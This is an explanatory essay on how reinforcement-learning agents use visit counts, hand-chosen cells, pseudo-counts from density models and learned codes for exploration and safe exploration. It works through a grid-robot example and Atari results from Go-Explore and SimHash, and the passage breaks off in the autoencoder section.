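# Learning state representations for exploration and safety in reinforcement learning

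## Visit counts and why states have to be merged

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment it does not know in advance. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. It is not given a list of correct actions, so it has to gather its own evidence, and it has none about places it has never been. Exploring those places may lead it to the best rewards, but may also expose it to hazards.

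Counting visits is a simple way to handle both exploration and safety. The agent counts how often it has been in each situation, then seeks out rarely visited situations to explore and treats them as risky to stay safe. This works well when the environment has few distinct situations. But with a camera or dozens of sensors, almost no reading recurs exactly, so the agent needs a representation (or encoder), a function that turns each reading into a shorter description. Readings with the same description share one count.

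### A robot on a grid

Suppose a cleaning robot works on a four-by-four grid of squares. One square holds a charging dock, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for arriving there. Another square opens onto a stairwell. The robot can try to move north, south, east or west, but its wheels sometimes slip and it stays where it was.

The state is everything in the environment that affects what happens next, which here is the square the robot occupies. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. If the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there, the problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) defines an MDP by five items: the set of states S, the set of actions A, the probabilities T(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads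 to state s′, the rewards R(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discount factor multiplies a reward k steps in the future by γᵏ. If no reward exceeds 1, no policy's expected total discounted reward can exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 20 when γ is 0.95.

A real robot has to infer its state from observations, such as camera images. The classical theory of counting assumes that the agent sees its state directly, for example as the number of its square on a grid.

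### The count bonus

An agent that always takes the action with the best record so far can settle on a mediocre one. Strehl and Littman illustrate this with a toy problem, RiverSwim, which has six states in a row and a current flowing left. Swimming left always works, and doing so at the left end gives a reward of 5. Swimming right usually leaves the agent where it is, but the reward at the far right end is 10,000. An agent that follows its best estimate and mixes in some random moves learns slowly here, because it has to choose to swim right many times in a row to reach the large reward.

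Strehl and Littman's algorithm, MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus), makes such runs worth planning. For each state and action it stores the number of tries n(s,a), the average reward R̂(s,a), and the fraction of tries T̂(s′|s,a) that ended in each next state. It then solves

Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T̂(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q(s′,a′) + β/√n(s,a)

and takes the action with the highest Q. The first two terms are the ordinary calculation of long-run value, using the agent's estimates in place of the truth. The third is the exploration bonus. It equals β after one try, half of β after four and a tenth of β after a hundred. A pair of state and action that the agent has never tried gets the largest value possible, 1/(1−γ). Since the bonus sits inside the equation, it spreads to neighbouring states: a square next to a little-used one gains value too, so the robot will plan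 a route of several moves to get there.

The square root comes from averaging. When an agent averages n independent readings, the random errors partly cancel, and the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For readings between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with probability at least 1−δ that the true mean lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the observed average. At 95 percent confidence, ten visits estimate the mean reward to within 0.43, and it takes a thousand visits, a hundred times as many, to get within 0.043. *#Exploration* (Tang, Houthooft and colleagues, 2016) cites an earlier proof that this inverse-square-root form is the best possible for a bonus.

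The constant β has to cover uncertainty about both the immediate reward and the next state. Strehl and Littman therefore apply the inequality to the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, a sum that can reach 1/(1−γ). This gives β = (1/(1−γ))·√(ln(2|S||A|m/δ)/2), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and m is the number of tries of each state-action pair after which the algorithm ignores further data. With β this large, the computed values are very unlikely ever to fall below the true optimal values.

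That optimism is what yields a guarantee. Suppose the agent follows the policy that looks best. If the policy keeps to well-tried pairs, the estimates are accurate and the policy really is close to optimal. Otherwise the agent soon runs into a pair with few tries and learns something, and each pair can supply only m such lessons. So the number of poor steps, those at which the agent's policy is worth more than ε less than the best one from where it stands, has a limit. Ignoring logarithms, the limit is proportional to

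|S|²|A| / (ε³(1−γ)⁶).

One factor of |S| comes from the |S||A| pairs the agent has to learn about. The other comes from m, because the agent estimates a probability for each of |S| possible next states for every pair, and the number of tries needed to get all of those probabilities right is proportional to |S|. |S|²|A| is 1,024 on the sixteen-square floor and 16,384 on a floor twice as long and twice as wide.

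This worst-case limit is loose. In RiverSwim, with γ at 0.95, the formula sets β to at least 25 times the largest reward for any m and δ, but the value that worked best in Strehl and Littman's experiment was 0.4 times the largest reward.

The dependence on the square of |S| is avoidable as well. The best lower limit that Strehl and Littman could cite grew only in proportion to |S|, and later work closed the gap in a slightly different setting, where the agent acts in episodes of H steps before restarting. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proved that about SAH³/ε² episodes suffice to find a policy within ε of the best, where S and A are now the numbers of states and actions. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better in the worst case. An agent can therefore plan well with far fewer samples than its table of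 transition probabilities has entries, but the number it needs still grows in proportion to the number of states, which hardly matters when there are only sixteen squares.

### When some states carry a cost

So far the stairwell is just a square with no reward. To express that the robot must not fall down it, researchers use a constrained MDP, which assigns a cost c(s,a) to each state and action. The agent has to maximise expected reward while keeping the expected total cost of an episode within a budget. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that should arrive quickly without crossing the middle of the road. In this section an unsafe state is one the designer marks as a failure, such as the stairwell.

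The robot does not know the costs beforehand either. It estimates them as it estimates rewards, by averaging what happened. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, give both estimates the same margin of error, √(ln(HSAK/δ)/N), where K is the number of episodes and N is the number of visits to that state and action at that step of the episode. The estimate of harm thus rests on the visit count just as the estimate of reward does. If the robot has crossed a square once without falling, Hoeffding's inequality at 95 percent rules out nothing: the chance of a fall could be anywhere from 0 to 1. After a hundred safe crossings the inequality still allows about 14 percent. (An exact calculation for a record with no falls at all brings this down to 3 percent, which is also a matter of how many crossings there were.)

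Exploration and safety use visit counts in opposite ways. The algorithm of Liu, Zhou and colleagues adds a multiple of 1/√n to the estimated reward of each pair and another multiple to its estimated cost. The first addition draws the agent towards pairs it has seldom tried, while the second makes those same pairs look dangerous. To avoid a deadlock at the start, when every count is zero, the agent runs a policy that the designer already knows to be strictly within budget. It continues until the policy's inflated cost estimate drops below the midpoint between the policy's true cost and the budget. Only then may it choose among other policies whose inflated cost stays within budget. Liu and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, there is a high probability that no episode's policy exceeds the budget. Yu and colleagues also assume that such a safe policy is known, because a learner that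 starts with no information can hardly satisfy a constraint in its first episodes.

Adding constraints does not have to make the required number of episodes grow faster with the number of states. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) shows that if the final policy may exceed the budget by ε, about SAH³/ε² episodes are enough, the same as without any constraint. If the final policy may not exceed the budget at all, about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes are enough, where ζ is the gap between the budget and the lowest cost any policy can achieve. With episodes of H = 20 steps and a gap of ζ = 2, that is about a hundred times as many episodes. Even then, the agent can exceed the budget during training, because the guarantee covers only the final policy.

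A budget for a whole episode is also a fairly weak notion of safety, because careful steps can offset a risky one. Zuo, Stradi and Xue (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, impose the constraint at every step, which is closer to what an agent near a stairwell needs. Their agent must learn which actions are safe while limiting its violations, and their bound on those violations contains a term in S²A. All of these results are for tables with one row per state.

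### Why exact counts fail on images

Now suppose the robot sees camera images instead of square numbers. Even a camera with 100 pixels and 256 levels of brightness can produce about 10²⁴¹ different images. When the robot returns to a square, the light has changed or the robot stands at a slightly different angle, so the image is new. If the robot counts images, nearly every count is zero or one.

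Tang and colleagues write that counting is usually thought not to work in such settings because "most states will only occur once". Sasikumar (2017) explains in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* that most counts stay at zero throughout training, so nearly all states carry the same bonus and the agent gets no direction from it. An unvisited state may share almost all its features with one the agent has visited a thousand times, but its count is still zero because the table counts each state separately.

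Low visit counts cause a different problem for safety. With counts of zero or one, the margin on every cost estimate covers the whole range from harmless to certain disaster. A robot that follows the rule of Liu, Zhou and colleagues would never bring the inflated cost of its starting policy below the threshold, so it would repeat that policy forever, staying safe but learning nothing. The improved bounds don't help, because a number of episodes proportional to 10²⁴¹ is as useless as one proportional to its square.

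### Two ways to merge wrongly

The remedy is to let observations share counts. An abstraction groups states into cells and treats each cell as one state. In *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction*, Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare (2018) analyzed MBIE-EB running on cells. The bonus uses the count of a cell, which is the sum of the counts of its states. The limit on poor steps then depends on the square of the number of cells, regardless of how many states they contain. If the robot groups its floor into four blocks of four squares, |S|²|A| falls from 1,024 to 64.

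This speed can come with a worse final policy. Ali Taïga and colleagues consider abstractions that merge two states only if their rewards, and their probabilities of leading to each of the other cells, differ by at most a small η. Their guarantee for the learned policy allows a loss of up to three times the error in value that merging can introduce. They also prove that for any η between 0 and 1, there are problems in which the best policy for the merged version is worse than the best policy for the real one. Longer training cannot close that gap, because merging discards the information needed to close it.

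One way an abstraction can go wrong is by merging states that differ in a way that matters. Suppose the stairwell shares a block with three ordinary squares, and the robot drives over those three every day but never enters the stairwell. The block then has a high visit count and an average cost of zero, so the exploration bonus and the robot's caution both fade, even though the robot has never visited the stairwell and would fall if it did. More driving along the same routes narrows the margin of error around the cost estimate but doesn't correct it. The block's behaviour also depends on which square the robot is in, so the estimates shift whenever the robot changes its routes.

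The opposite error is to separate states that do not differ in any way that matters. Suppose the robot's camera can see a wall clock, and the representation gives each square a new description every minute. The visits to one square are then spread over hundreds of cells. The robot goes back to look at the dock at 3:10 because it has only seen it at 3:09, and it still moves cautiously over floor it has crossed a thousand times. More visits will eventually fix this if the number of cells is finite and the readings repeat, but no number of visits is enough if new readings never stop arriving.

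Which differences between states matter depends on what the visit counts are for. The similarity test of Ali Taïga and colleagues compares rewards and transitions but not costs. A harmless square and a harmful one could therefore pass it if neither gives a reward and both lead to the same places. Before the robot has found the dock, no square gives a reward, so rewards can't be used to tell any two squares apart. Comparing transitions requires data from both squares, which the robot lacks for squares it hasn't explored.

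Tang and colleagues say that similar states should ideally share a count, while distant states should have separate counts. Sasikumar calls finding a suitable measure of similarity the key challenge. On the grid this is easy, because anyone can see that states should be compared by square, ignoring the clock. In a new environment, which the agent knows only through its sensors, a person or an algorithm has to decide which differences the representation should keep.

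## Hand-chosen cells and where they break down

The simplest way to build a representation is to let a person decide which differences between observations matter. A programmer writes a fixed rule that assigns every observation to a cell, and the agent counts its visits to each cell during training.

There is a strong case for choosing cells by hand. A hand-written rule takes almost no computation and needs no training data, so the agent has usable counts from its first steps. Because the rule never changes, a count of forty refers to the same set of states at the end of training as at the start. When Tang and colleagues also tried a code learned by a neural network, they had to shorten the code or slow the network's training to keep the code from drifting. Anyone can read a hand-written rule and check which states it merges, for instance whether the stairwell has its own cell, before a robot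 relies on the counts. A person also often knows things about the task that the agent would need a great many trials to discover.

Between 2016 and 2020, methods that used hand-chosen cells got some of the best scores on the Atari video games that researchers used at the time to test exploration. The same experiments show fairly clearly where the approach fails.

### Random planes and brightness grids

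SimHash, the basic rule in Tang and colleagues' experiments, requires hardly any knowledge of the task. It computes

φ(s) = sgn(A g(s)).

Here g(s) turns the state into a list of D numbers, which may just be the sensor readings or pixels themselves. A is a k × D matrix that the program fills once with random draws from a normal distribution. The product A g(s) is a list of k numbers, and sgn keeps only the sign of each, giving a string of k bits. All states with the same string form one cell. The agent receives a bonus of β/√n, where n is the number of visits to the cell.

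Each row of A defines a plane through the origin, and the corresponding bit records which side of it the state is on. A random plane separates two states with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between them, so they share all k bits with probability (1 − θ/π)ᵏ. Two states one degree apart share a 16-bit code 91 percent of the time, but a 256-bit code only 24 percent of the time. The number of bits therefore sets how finely the rule divides the state space. The code depends only on the direction of g's output, so if g passes on raw pixels, doubling the brightness of every pixel doesn't change the code.

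Tang and colleagues tested 32-bit codes on four simulated control tasks with rare rewards. In HalfCheetah, for example, a running robot gets no reward until it has moved five units forward. TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, failed completely on these tasks when it relied on random noise in its actions, but reached the goal in all four with the SimHash bonus. VIME, a method that rewards an agent for gaining information about how the environment behaves, did better than SimHash on HalfCheetah and worse on SwimmerGather, a task for a swimming robot.

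The bonus works less directly here than in MBIE-EB, where it spreads to neighbouring states as soon as the agent plans. TRPO learns only from what the agent has already experienced, so the agent must reach a new cell by chance before the bonus can have any effect.

For Atari screens Tang and colleagues gave g more to do. BASS (Basic Abstraction of the ScreenShots) builds on what people know about these games: the resolution is low, most objects are large and of one colour, and winning depends mostly on where objects are and how they move. BASS divides the screen into square blocks of C by C pixels, averages each colour channel within a block, and sorts the average into one of B bins:

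feature(i,j,z) = ⌊ (B / 255C²) Σ I(x,y,z) ⌋.

The sum runs over the pixels (x,y) in block (i,j), and I(x,y,z) is the brightness of colour channel z on a scale from 0 to 255. The program then hashes the whole list of bins into a single code.

Tang and colleagues set both C and B to 20, so each bin spans 12.75 levels of brightness. The resulting code shows roughly where things are but doesn't capture small movements. For example, a character of 8 by 8 pixels and brightness 200 on a black background raises the average of its block to 32, which falls in bin 2. The character can move anywhere within the block without changing the code. Once half of it has crossed into the next block, both averages are 16 and both blocks fall in bin 1.

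| Average score after 50 million steps | No bonus | SimHash on pixels | SimHash on BASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 16.5 | 31.6 | 28.4 |
| Frostbite | 2,869 | 4,683 | 3,150 |
| Gravitar | 486 | 468 | 604 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 238 |
| Solaris | 2,758 | 2,897 | 1,201 |
| Venture | 121 | 263 | 616 |

Each figure averages five runs. BASS helped most on Venture and Montezuma's Revenge, where it captured object positions better than raw pixels did. But it more than halved the score on Solaris, so general knowledge about Atari games evidently did not fit every game. Montezuma's Revenge requires precise sequences of hundreds of actions between rewards. BASS scored 238 there, far below the 3,439 of an earlier method that infers visit counts from a model of how probable each screen is.

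### Go-Explore

Three years later, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) used hand-chosen cells differently in *Go-Explore* and did far better on Montezuma's Revenge. They suspected that exploration bonuses have two faults. First, an agent can use up the bonus on the way to a promising frontier, drift off to another area, and then have no incentive to go back. Second, the random actions an agent takes to find new states knock it off course when it tries to return to a distant one.

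Go-Explore therefore keeps an archive of every cell it has found, with the best known route to it and a saved copy of the game at that point. It picks a cell, favouring those with few visits, and restores the saved game. From there it takes random actions for up to 100 frames, repeating the previous action 95 percent of the time, and adds any new cells to the archive. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score than before, or with the same score in fewer steps, it replaces the stored route. This phase uses no neural network. A second phase trains one to play from pixels under random disturbances, using the best routes as demonstrations.

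Ecoffet and colleagues tried two kinds of cell. For the first, the program converts the screen to greyscale, shrinks it to 11 by 8 pixels and rounds each pixel to one of 8 brightness levels. The second uses domain knowledge. For Montezuma's Revenge, a cell consists of the character's position on a grid of 16-by-16-pixel squares, the room, the level, and the rooms in which the character found the keys it holds. For Pitfall, a game with only 32 rewards scattered over 255 rooms, it consists of position and room. Extracting this information took little work. In both games the program finds the character by searching for pixels with a red value of 228, and detects a new room when the character jumps from one edge of the screen to the other.

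*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up, used a program to set the size of the shrunken screen and the number of grey levels for each game. The table gives mean scores after the second phase.

| | Cells from shrunken screens | Cells from domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, 2019 | 43,763 | 666,474 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, 2020 | 43,791 | 1,731,645 |
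| Pitfall, 2019 | no reward found | 59,494 |
| Pitfall, 2020 | 6,954 | 102,571 |

For comparison, the average human scores 4,753 on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,463 on Pitfall, and the human record on Montezuma's Revenge was 1.2 million. Domain knowledge also made Go-Explore faster. In the 2019 experiments, Go-Explore solved the first level of Montezuma's Revenge after an average of 58 million frames with cells based on domain knowledge, compared with 640 million with shrunken screens. The second average excludes the 43 percent of runs that never solved the level.

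Better cells explain only part of Go-Explore's lead over earlier methods. In the 2020 paper, Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a chosen shelf, and they ran a conventional learner with a 1/√n bonus on the same cells as Go-Explore. The conventional learner found no reward in 2 billion frames. Go-Explore explored for 20 million frames, and 99 percent of its runs ended in a reliable policy. Since the cells were identical, the difference must come from how the two methods used them. Go-Explore also benefited from restoring saved games, which is impossible with a physical robot. A version that returns to cells by playing, again with domain knowledge, scored 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, still well above the average human.

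Beating the average human on these games stopped being an open problem in 2020. That year, Go-Explore's first phase found routes with above-human scores in all 55 games that Ecoffet and colleagues tried. Its trained policies beat the average human on all eleven games that were still unsolved or considered hard to explore. An unrelated algorithm, Agent57, passed the human average on every Atari game at about the same time, though under easier test conditions. The scores above are therefore outdated, but we can still learn from how they depended on the choice of cells.

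### How many cells a run can fill

Dividing every quantity into bins works when there are few quantities. HalfCheetah's state has 20 dimensions, so ten bins per dimension make 10²⁰ cells. One of Tang and colleagues' Atari runs lasted 5 × 10⁷ steps, and a HalfCheetah run of that length could enter at most one cell in two trillion. Three bins per dimension still give 3.5 billion cells, about 70 for every step. Two bins give about a million cells, and the run could in principle visit each one nearly fifty times, but the code would then record only whether each reading is high or low.

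A huge number of possible cells is a problem because, in many dimensions, the agent tends not to keep returning to the same few. Suppose the robot comes back to an earlier posture with every reading off by a tenth of a bin's width. Each reading has a 90 percent chance of landing in its old bin. If the readings are independent, the chance that all 20 do so is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent, compared with 81 percent for two readings. SimHash limits the number of codes, to 4.3 billion with the 32 bits used for HalfCheetah, but it treats all dimensions alike, so a reading irrelevant to running can change the code as easily as a relevant one.

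Go-Explore's shrunken screens have far more possible codes than that. With 88 pixels and 8 grey levels, the total is 8⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10⁷⁹. The scheme works only because play reaches very few of them. The game draws the same rooms repeatedly, and little moves except the character and a few objects. The 2020 version kept its archive manageable by choosing new cells when the old ones produced more than about 50,000 entries.

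The rule itself does not limit the number of cells. When Ecoffet and colleagues tried 16 grey levels instead of 8 on Pitfall in 2019, they multiplied the number of possible cells by 2⁸⁸. The program found up to 30 rooms, compared with 22 at 8 levels, and then ran out of memory.

Domain knowledge avoids the problem by reducing the number of dimensions. A screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high holds at most 140 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, so on such a grid all 255 rooms of Pitfall make fewer than 36,000 cells. The robot arm's cells recorded the gripper's position in boxes half a metre wide, whether the gripper touched or held the object, whether the object was on the target shelf, and, where a shelf had a door, the positions of the door and latch. They left out the angles of the arm's nine independently controlled joints. This approach works only if somebody knows which quantities the agent doesn't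 need.

### Screens that look alike

Having few cells doesn't help if the rule groups the wrong states, as a rule that compares screens by brightness often does. Many places in Pitfall look almost identical but require different actions. The 2019 version visited 22 rooms and found no reward, which Ecoffet and colleagues attributed to these similar-looking places. With the room number included in the cell, it visited all 255 rooms. The program could work out that number only by tracking every screen change since the start of the game, so a rule based on one screen at a time could not have supplied it.

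The agent did collect rewards in Pitfall with the automatically chosen cells of 2020, so choosing a better resolution solves part of the problem. But it earned about a fifteenth of what it did with cells that included room numbers.

Small objects can vanish for a related reason. Each pixel of an 11-by-8 screen averages about 380 pixels of the original, and each grey level covers about 32 of the original brightness levels. An object of 50 pixels that differs from its background by 100 levels shifts the average by about 13, which more often than not leaves the code unchanged. This is true whether the object is a decoration, a key or the edge of a stairwell. A robot that uses counts to judge danger may therefore have a hazard in the same cell as safe floor, which is the wrong merge described in the previous section.

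Tang and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in Montezuma's Revenge. They wrote a rule for this game, called SmartHash, that reads the room number, the character's position and a few other facts from the game's memory. The score fell when they added enemy positions. When they later re-examined their BASS codes, they found that the codes clearly separated screens that looked different but gave no special weight to the room, even though the agent needed to enter new rooms.

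SmartHash scored about 3,500, against 238 for BASS in the main experiments. Most of that difference arose because the policy itself also read the game's memory instead of the screen in the SmartHash experiments. With that change alone, BASS scored 2,500. Better cells account for the remaining factor of about 1.4.

### Settings that do not carry over

Even with a sensible rule, someone must choose how fine the cells are. Tang and colleagues varied the length of the SimHash code on two games. They scaled β down as the code grew longer, because finer cells have lower counts and would otherwise earn larger bonuses.

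| Bits | Chance that two states one degree apart share a cell | Frostbite | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 91% | 3,326 | 0 |
| 64 | 70% | 4,029 | 218 |
| 128 | 49% | 3,932 | 142 |
| 256 | 24% | 4,683 | 263 |
| 512 | 6% | 1,117 | 306 |
| No bonus | – | 2,869 | 121 |

With 16 bits there are only 65,536 codes, too few to separate states that differ in meaning, and the agent scored nothing on Venture. With 512 bits the code picked up trivial details of the Frostbite screen, so every state seemed new and equally worth exploring, and the agent did much worse than one with no bonus. Yet 512 bits gave the best result on Venture. Scores vary from run to run, so the small differences in the table may be chance, but the drop on Frostbite is too large for that. A programmer who chose the code length on Venture and then used it on Frostbite would have made exploration worse by adding the bonus.

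SmartHash has a similar setting, the size of the squares it uses to divide up the character's position. On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored 2,598 with squares of size 1, 2,500 with size 5, 3,533 with size 10, 3,025 with size 20, 2,500 with size 40 and 1,921 with size 60. Scores varied less with this setting than SimHash's did on Frostbite, probably because the code contains the room number at every square size. With squares of size 10 and twice the usual training, the agent reached 6,600.

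The size of the bonus needs tuning too. In a separate test on Frostbite, with 30 runs per setting and the game's memory as input, a 256-bit code scored 7,849 with β at 0.2 and 374 with β at 1.6, slightly less than the 397 without a bonus. Tang and colleagues point out that most of the settings they tried beat no bonus, and that a coarse search is enough to find good ones. Such a search is reasonable for a video game, where a failed run wastes only computing time, but much less attractive when a physical robot has to explore with the bad settings.

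Later users of these rules also had to adjust them. In *Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) tested an exploration algorithm in three environments and counted differently in each. They used 32-bit SimHash codes in a chain of 100 states, 128-bit codes in a maze, and Go-Explore's 11-by-8 screens in Montezuma's Revenge.

Text games have no screen image to shrink, so *Exploration Based Language Learning for Text-Based Games* (2020) adapts Go-Explore by turning each word of an observation into a list of numbers, adding the lists, and attaching the reward collected so far. The sum ignores word order, so "the key is on the box" and "the box is on the key" fall into the same cell unless the rewards differ.

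A program can take over part of this tuning. The 2020 version of Go-Explore regularly tries new values for the width, height and number of grey levels of the shrunken screen. It sorts a sample of up to 10,000 recent frames into cells under each proposal and keeps the one with the highest value of

O = H / L, where L = √(|n/T − 1| + 1).

H measures how evenly the frames are spread over the cells and equals 1 when every cell holds the same number. T is the desired number of cells and n the actual number. If n is four times T, L is 2, which halves the proposal's value. If n is smaller than T, L never exceeds √2, so the penalty for merging too much is fairly mild, and H also has to discourage it. With this formula, Ecoffet and colleagues got above-human scores on all eleven hard games without setting the resolution by hand.

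The formula contains no reward, action or information about what follows a frame. A rule that sorts frames by room and one that sorts them by a flickering background get the same value if they fill their cells equally evenly. Retuning can therefore be automated, at least in a simulator, and anyone who knows which dimensions to drop can manage a large number of them. But neither a better resolution nor a larger memory provides a measure of similarity that reflects what matters in the task. In all of these experiments, a person supplied that measure.

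*Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore* (2022) starts from this dependence. It warns that the agent "may fail to explore at all" if a cell leaves out something important about how the environment behaves. Its algorithm replaces cells with a representation learned while the agent explores. It estimates how densely past observations fill each region of that representation and uses the estimate to choose which states to return to. In the environments studied, the algorithm explored better than Go-Explore.

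## Compressing what the agent sees

We can train a model to predict or reconstruct observations and use what it learns to group them, instead of having a person choose the cells. A model with limited memory can't store every image separately, so to do well it has to use what images have in common, such as the walls of a room that stay put while a character moves. Images with the same structure then get similar probabilities or codes, so they can share a count.

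This approach needs no rewards and little knowledge of the task. Every image serves as training data, so the model can improve long before the agent earns its first reward. Its weakness is that it assumes a description good enough to predict or redraw an image also keeps the differences that matter for the task, and not too many others.

### Counts from probabilities

A density model assigns a probability to every possible observation, based on the observations so far. If the model were a table, an image seen N times in n steps would have probability N/n, and we could multiply by n to get the count. But a model of images spreads probability over an enormous number of possible images, so even a familiar image has a tiny probability, and we don't know what total to multiply it by.

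Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, solved this by looking at how much the probability rises when the model trains on the same image once more. Call the probability ρ before this extra training step and ρ′ after it. They require the rise to correspond to exactly one more visit:

ρ = N/n̂ and ρ′ = (N+1)/(n̂+1).

Here N is the pseudo-count and n̂ is an unknown total. The first equation gives n̂ = N/ρ. Putting that into the second gives ρ′(N/ρ + 1) = N + 1, and solving for N gives

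N = ρ(1−ρ′)/(ρ′−ρ).

Suppose the model is a plain table and the agent has seen an image twice in 100 steps. Then ρ = 0.02, and after one more sighting ρ′ = 3/101, or about 0.0297. The numerator is 0.02 × 98/101 and the denominator is 98/10,100, so N = 2, which matches the actual count.

The formula also works for models that generalise. If training on an image hardly changes its probability, the model had already learned most of what it could from that image, and N is large. An image the agent has never seen can therefore have a high pseudo-count if it resembles familiar ones. The formula requires that training on an image never lowers its probability, since N would otherwise be negative.

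Bellemare and colleagues used a simple density model called CTS, which predicts each pixel of a shrunken greyscale screen from neighbouring pixels. They first tested it on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The chicken waited for 250,000 frames, walked up for 250,000 frames, and then repeated both phases. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in proportion to the number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. By the end, the chicken had been at its starting position about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times, but the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these figures, and their ratio was also wrong.

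That was accurate enough to guide exploration. On Montezuma's Revenge, where most earlier agents scored close to zero, an agent with a bonus of 0.05/√(N + 0.01) learned within 50 million frames to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Bellemare and colleagues did not settle where the generalisation comes from. Every density model implies some measure of similarity between screens, but nobody had chosen that measure with exploration in mind.

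### Better density models

If good prediction leads to good grouping, a more accurate density model should give a better exploration bonus. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) tested this by replacing CTS with a small PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts each pixel from the ones before it.

A neural network doesn't fit the theory neatly. In a table, each visit changes a probability by an amount proportional to 1/n, and pseudo-counts keep pace with real counts only if the density model slows down in the same way. PixelCNN learned best at a constant rate. Ostrovski and colleagues therefore worked with the rise in log-probability, PG = log ρ′ − log ρ, which gives the pseudo-count approximately as

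N ≈ 1/(e^PG − 1).

(In the example above, this gives 2.06 instead of 2.) They multiplied PG by 0.1/√n so that it shrank over time, and set it to zero whenever training had lowered the probability.

PixelCNN reached a higher maximum score than CTS in 52 of 57 Atari games. The next table lists the seven games with the hardest exploration and the rarest rewards.

| Maximum score, average of three runs | CTS | PixelCNN |
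|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 31.7 | 31.7 |
| Gravitar | 498 | 859 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,706 | 2,514 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 8,359 | 15,807 |
| Solaris | 2,864 | 5,502 |
| Venture | 82 | 1,356 |

The more accurate model usually explored better, but it did worse on the best-known test of exploration, and neither model found any reward in Pitfall. Three runs per game are too few to draw firm conclusions from any single row.

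The learning rule mattered as much as the density model. Both agents mixed the usual one-step update with a Monte Carlo update, which learns from the total reward collected by the end of the episode. In the hardest games, neither the PixelCNN bonus nor the Monte Carlo update helped much alone, but together they produced rapid progress. Ostrovski and colleagues explain that the agent must learn from the bonus quickly because it soon fades.

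With a constant learning rate, the model always fits recent screens best, so the agent keeps earning some bonus for moving from one room to another, however often it has made that move. One agent kept returning to the right-hand side of a room in Montezuma's Revenge that held no reward. Ostrovski and colleagues regard such spots as useful milestones. But calculating a margin of error on a cost estimate requires a record of how often the agent has been somewhere, and a pseudo-count that depends on how recently it was there no longer provides one.

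### Counting features instead of pixels

A density model over pixels treats a new pattern of clouds as novel, just as it does a new room. In *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, Martin, Narayanan S. and colleagues (2017) argue that two states should count as similar only if they share the features that determine their value. Their agent already estimates a state's value as a weighted sum of fixed features, so they build their density model on those same features.

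The model treats the features as independent, so the probability of a state is the product of the probabilities of its feature values. After t steps, a feature value that has occurred Nᵢ times has probability (Nᵢ + ½)/(t + 1). Martin and colleagues give an example with three yes-or-no features, in which the agent has seen (0,1,0) three times and nothing else. The state (1,1,0), which differs in one feature, has probability 1/8 × 7/8 × 7/8, or about 0.1. The state (1,0,1), which differs in all three, has probability 0.002. The pseudo-count formula then gives counts of 3.1 for (0,1,0), 0.5 for (1,1,0) and 0.08 for (1,0,1).

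Because the model treats features as independent, it learns quickly but can't recognize when familiar features appear in a new combination. Suppose a robot has spent fifty steps carrying a load on level floor and fifty steps on stairs without a load. Each feature is present half the time, so the model gives "load on stairs" a probability of a quarter and a pseudo-count of about 38, although the robot has never carried a load on stairs.

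Martin and colleagues compared their bonus with random exploration, using the same features and learning algorithm. The bonus raised the average score from 400 to 2,745 on Montezuma's Revenge, from 0 to 1,169 on Venture and from 1,394 to 2,770 on Frostbite. On Freeway it lowered the score from 29.9 to 0. Many of the features active in Freeway are irrelevant to crossing the road, and the agent could earn bonuses by standing still while new arrangements of traffic went past. Reducing β from 0.05 to 0.035 fixed this. Still, features good enough for estimating value can be poor ones to count, because the weights of irrelevant features can shrink towards zero in a value estimate, while the density model treats all features equally.

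The method also needs a fixed list of features. Martin and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to combine it with deep networks, whose features change throughout training.

### Codes from an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct the image from that list. Tang and colleagues used an autoencoder to replace the hand-written rules described in the previous section. Their encoder ends in 256 units whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Rounding each output to 0 or 1 gives a 256-bit code.

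Rounding can discard differences that the decoder relies on. If a unit outputs 0.6 for one screen and 0.7 for another, the decoder can use the difference to redraw both screens perfectly, but both values round to 1 in the code. Training on the rounded values directly doesn't work, because rounding is flat almost everywhere and gives the network no gradient to learn from.

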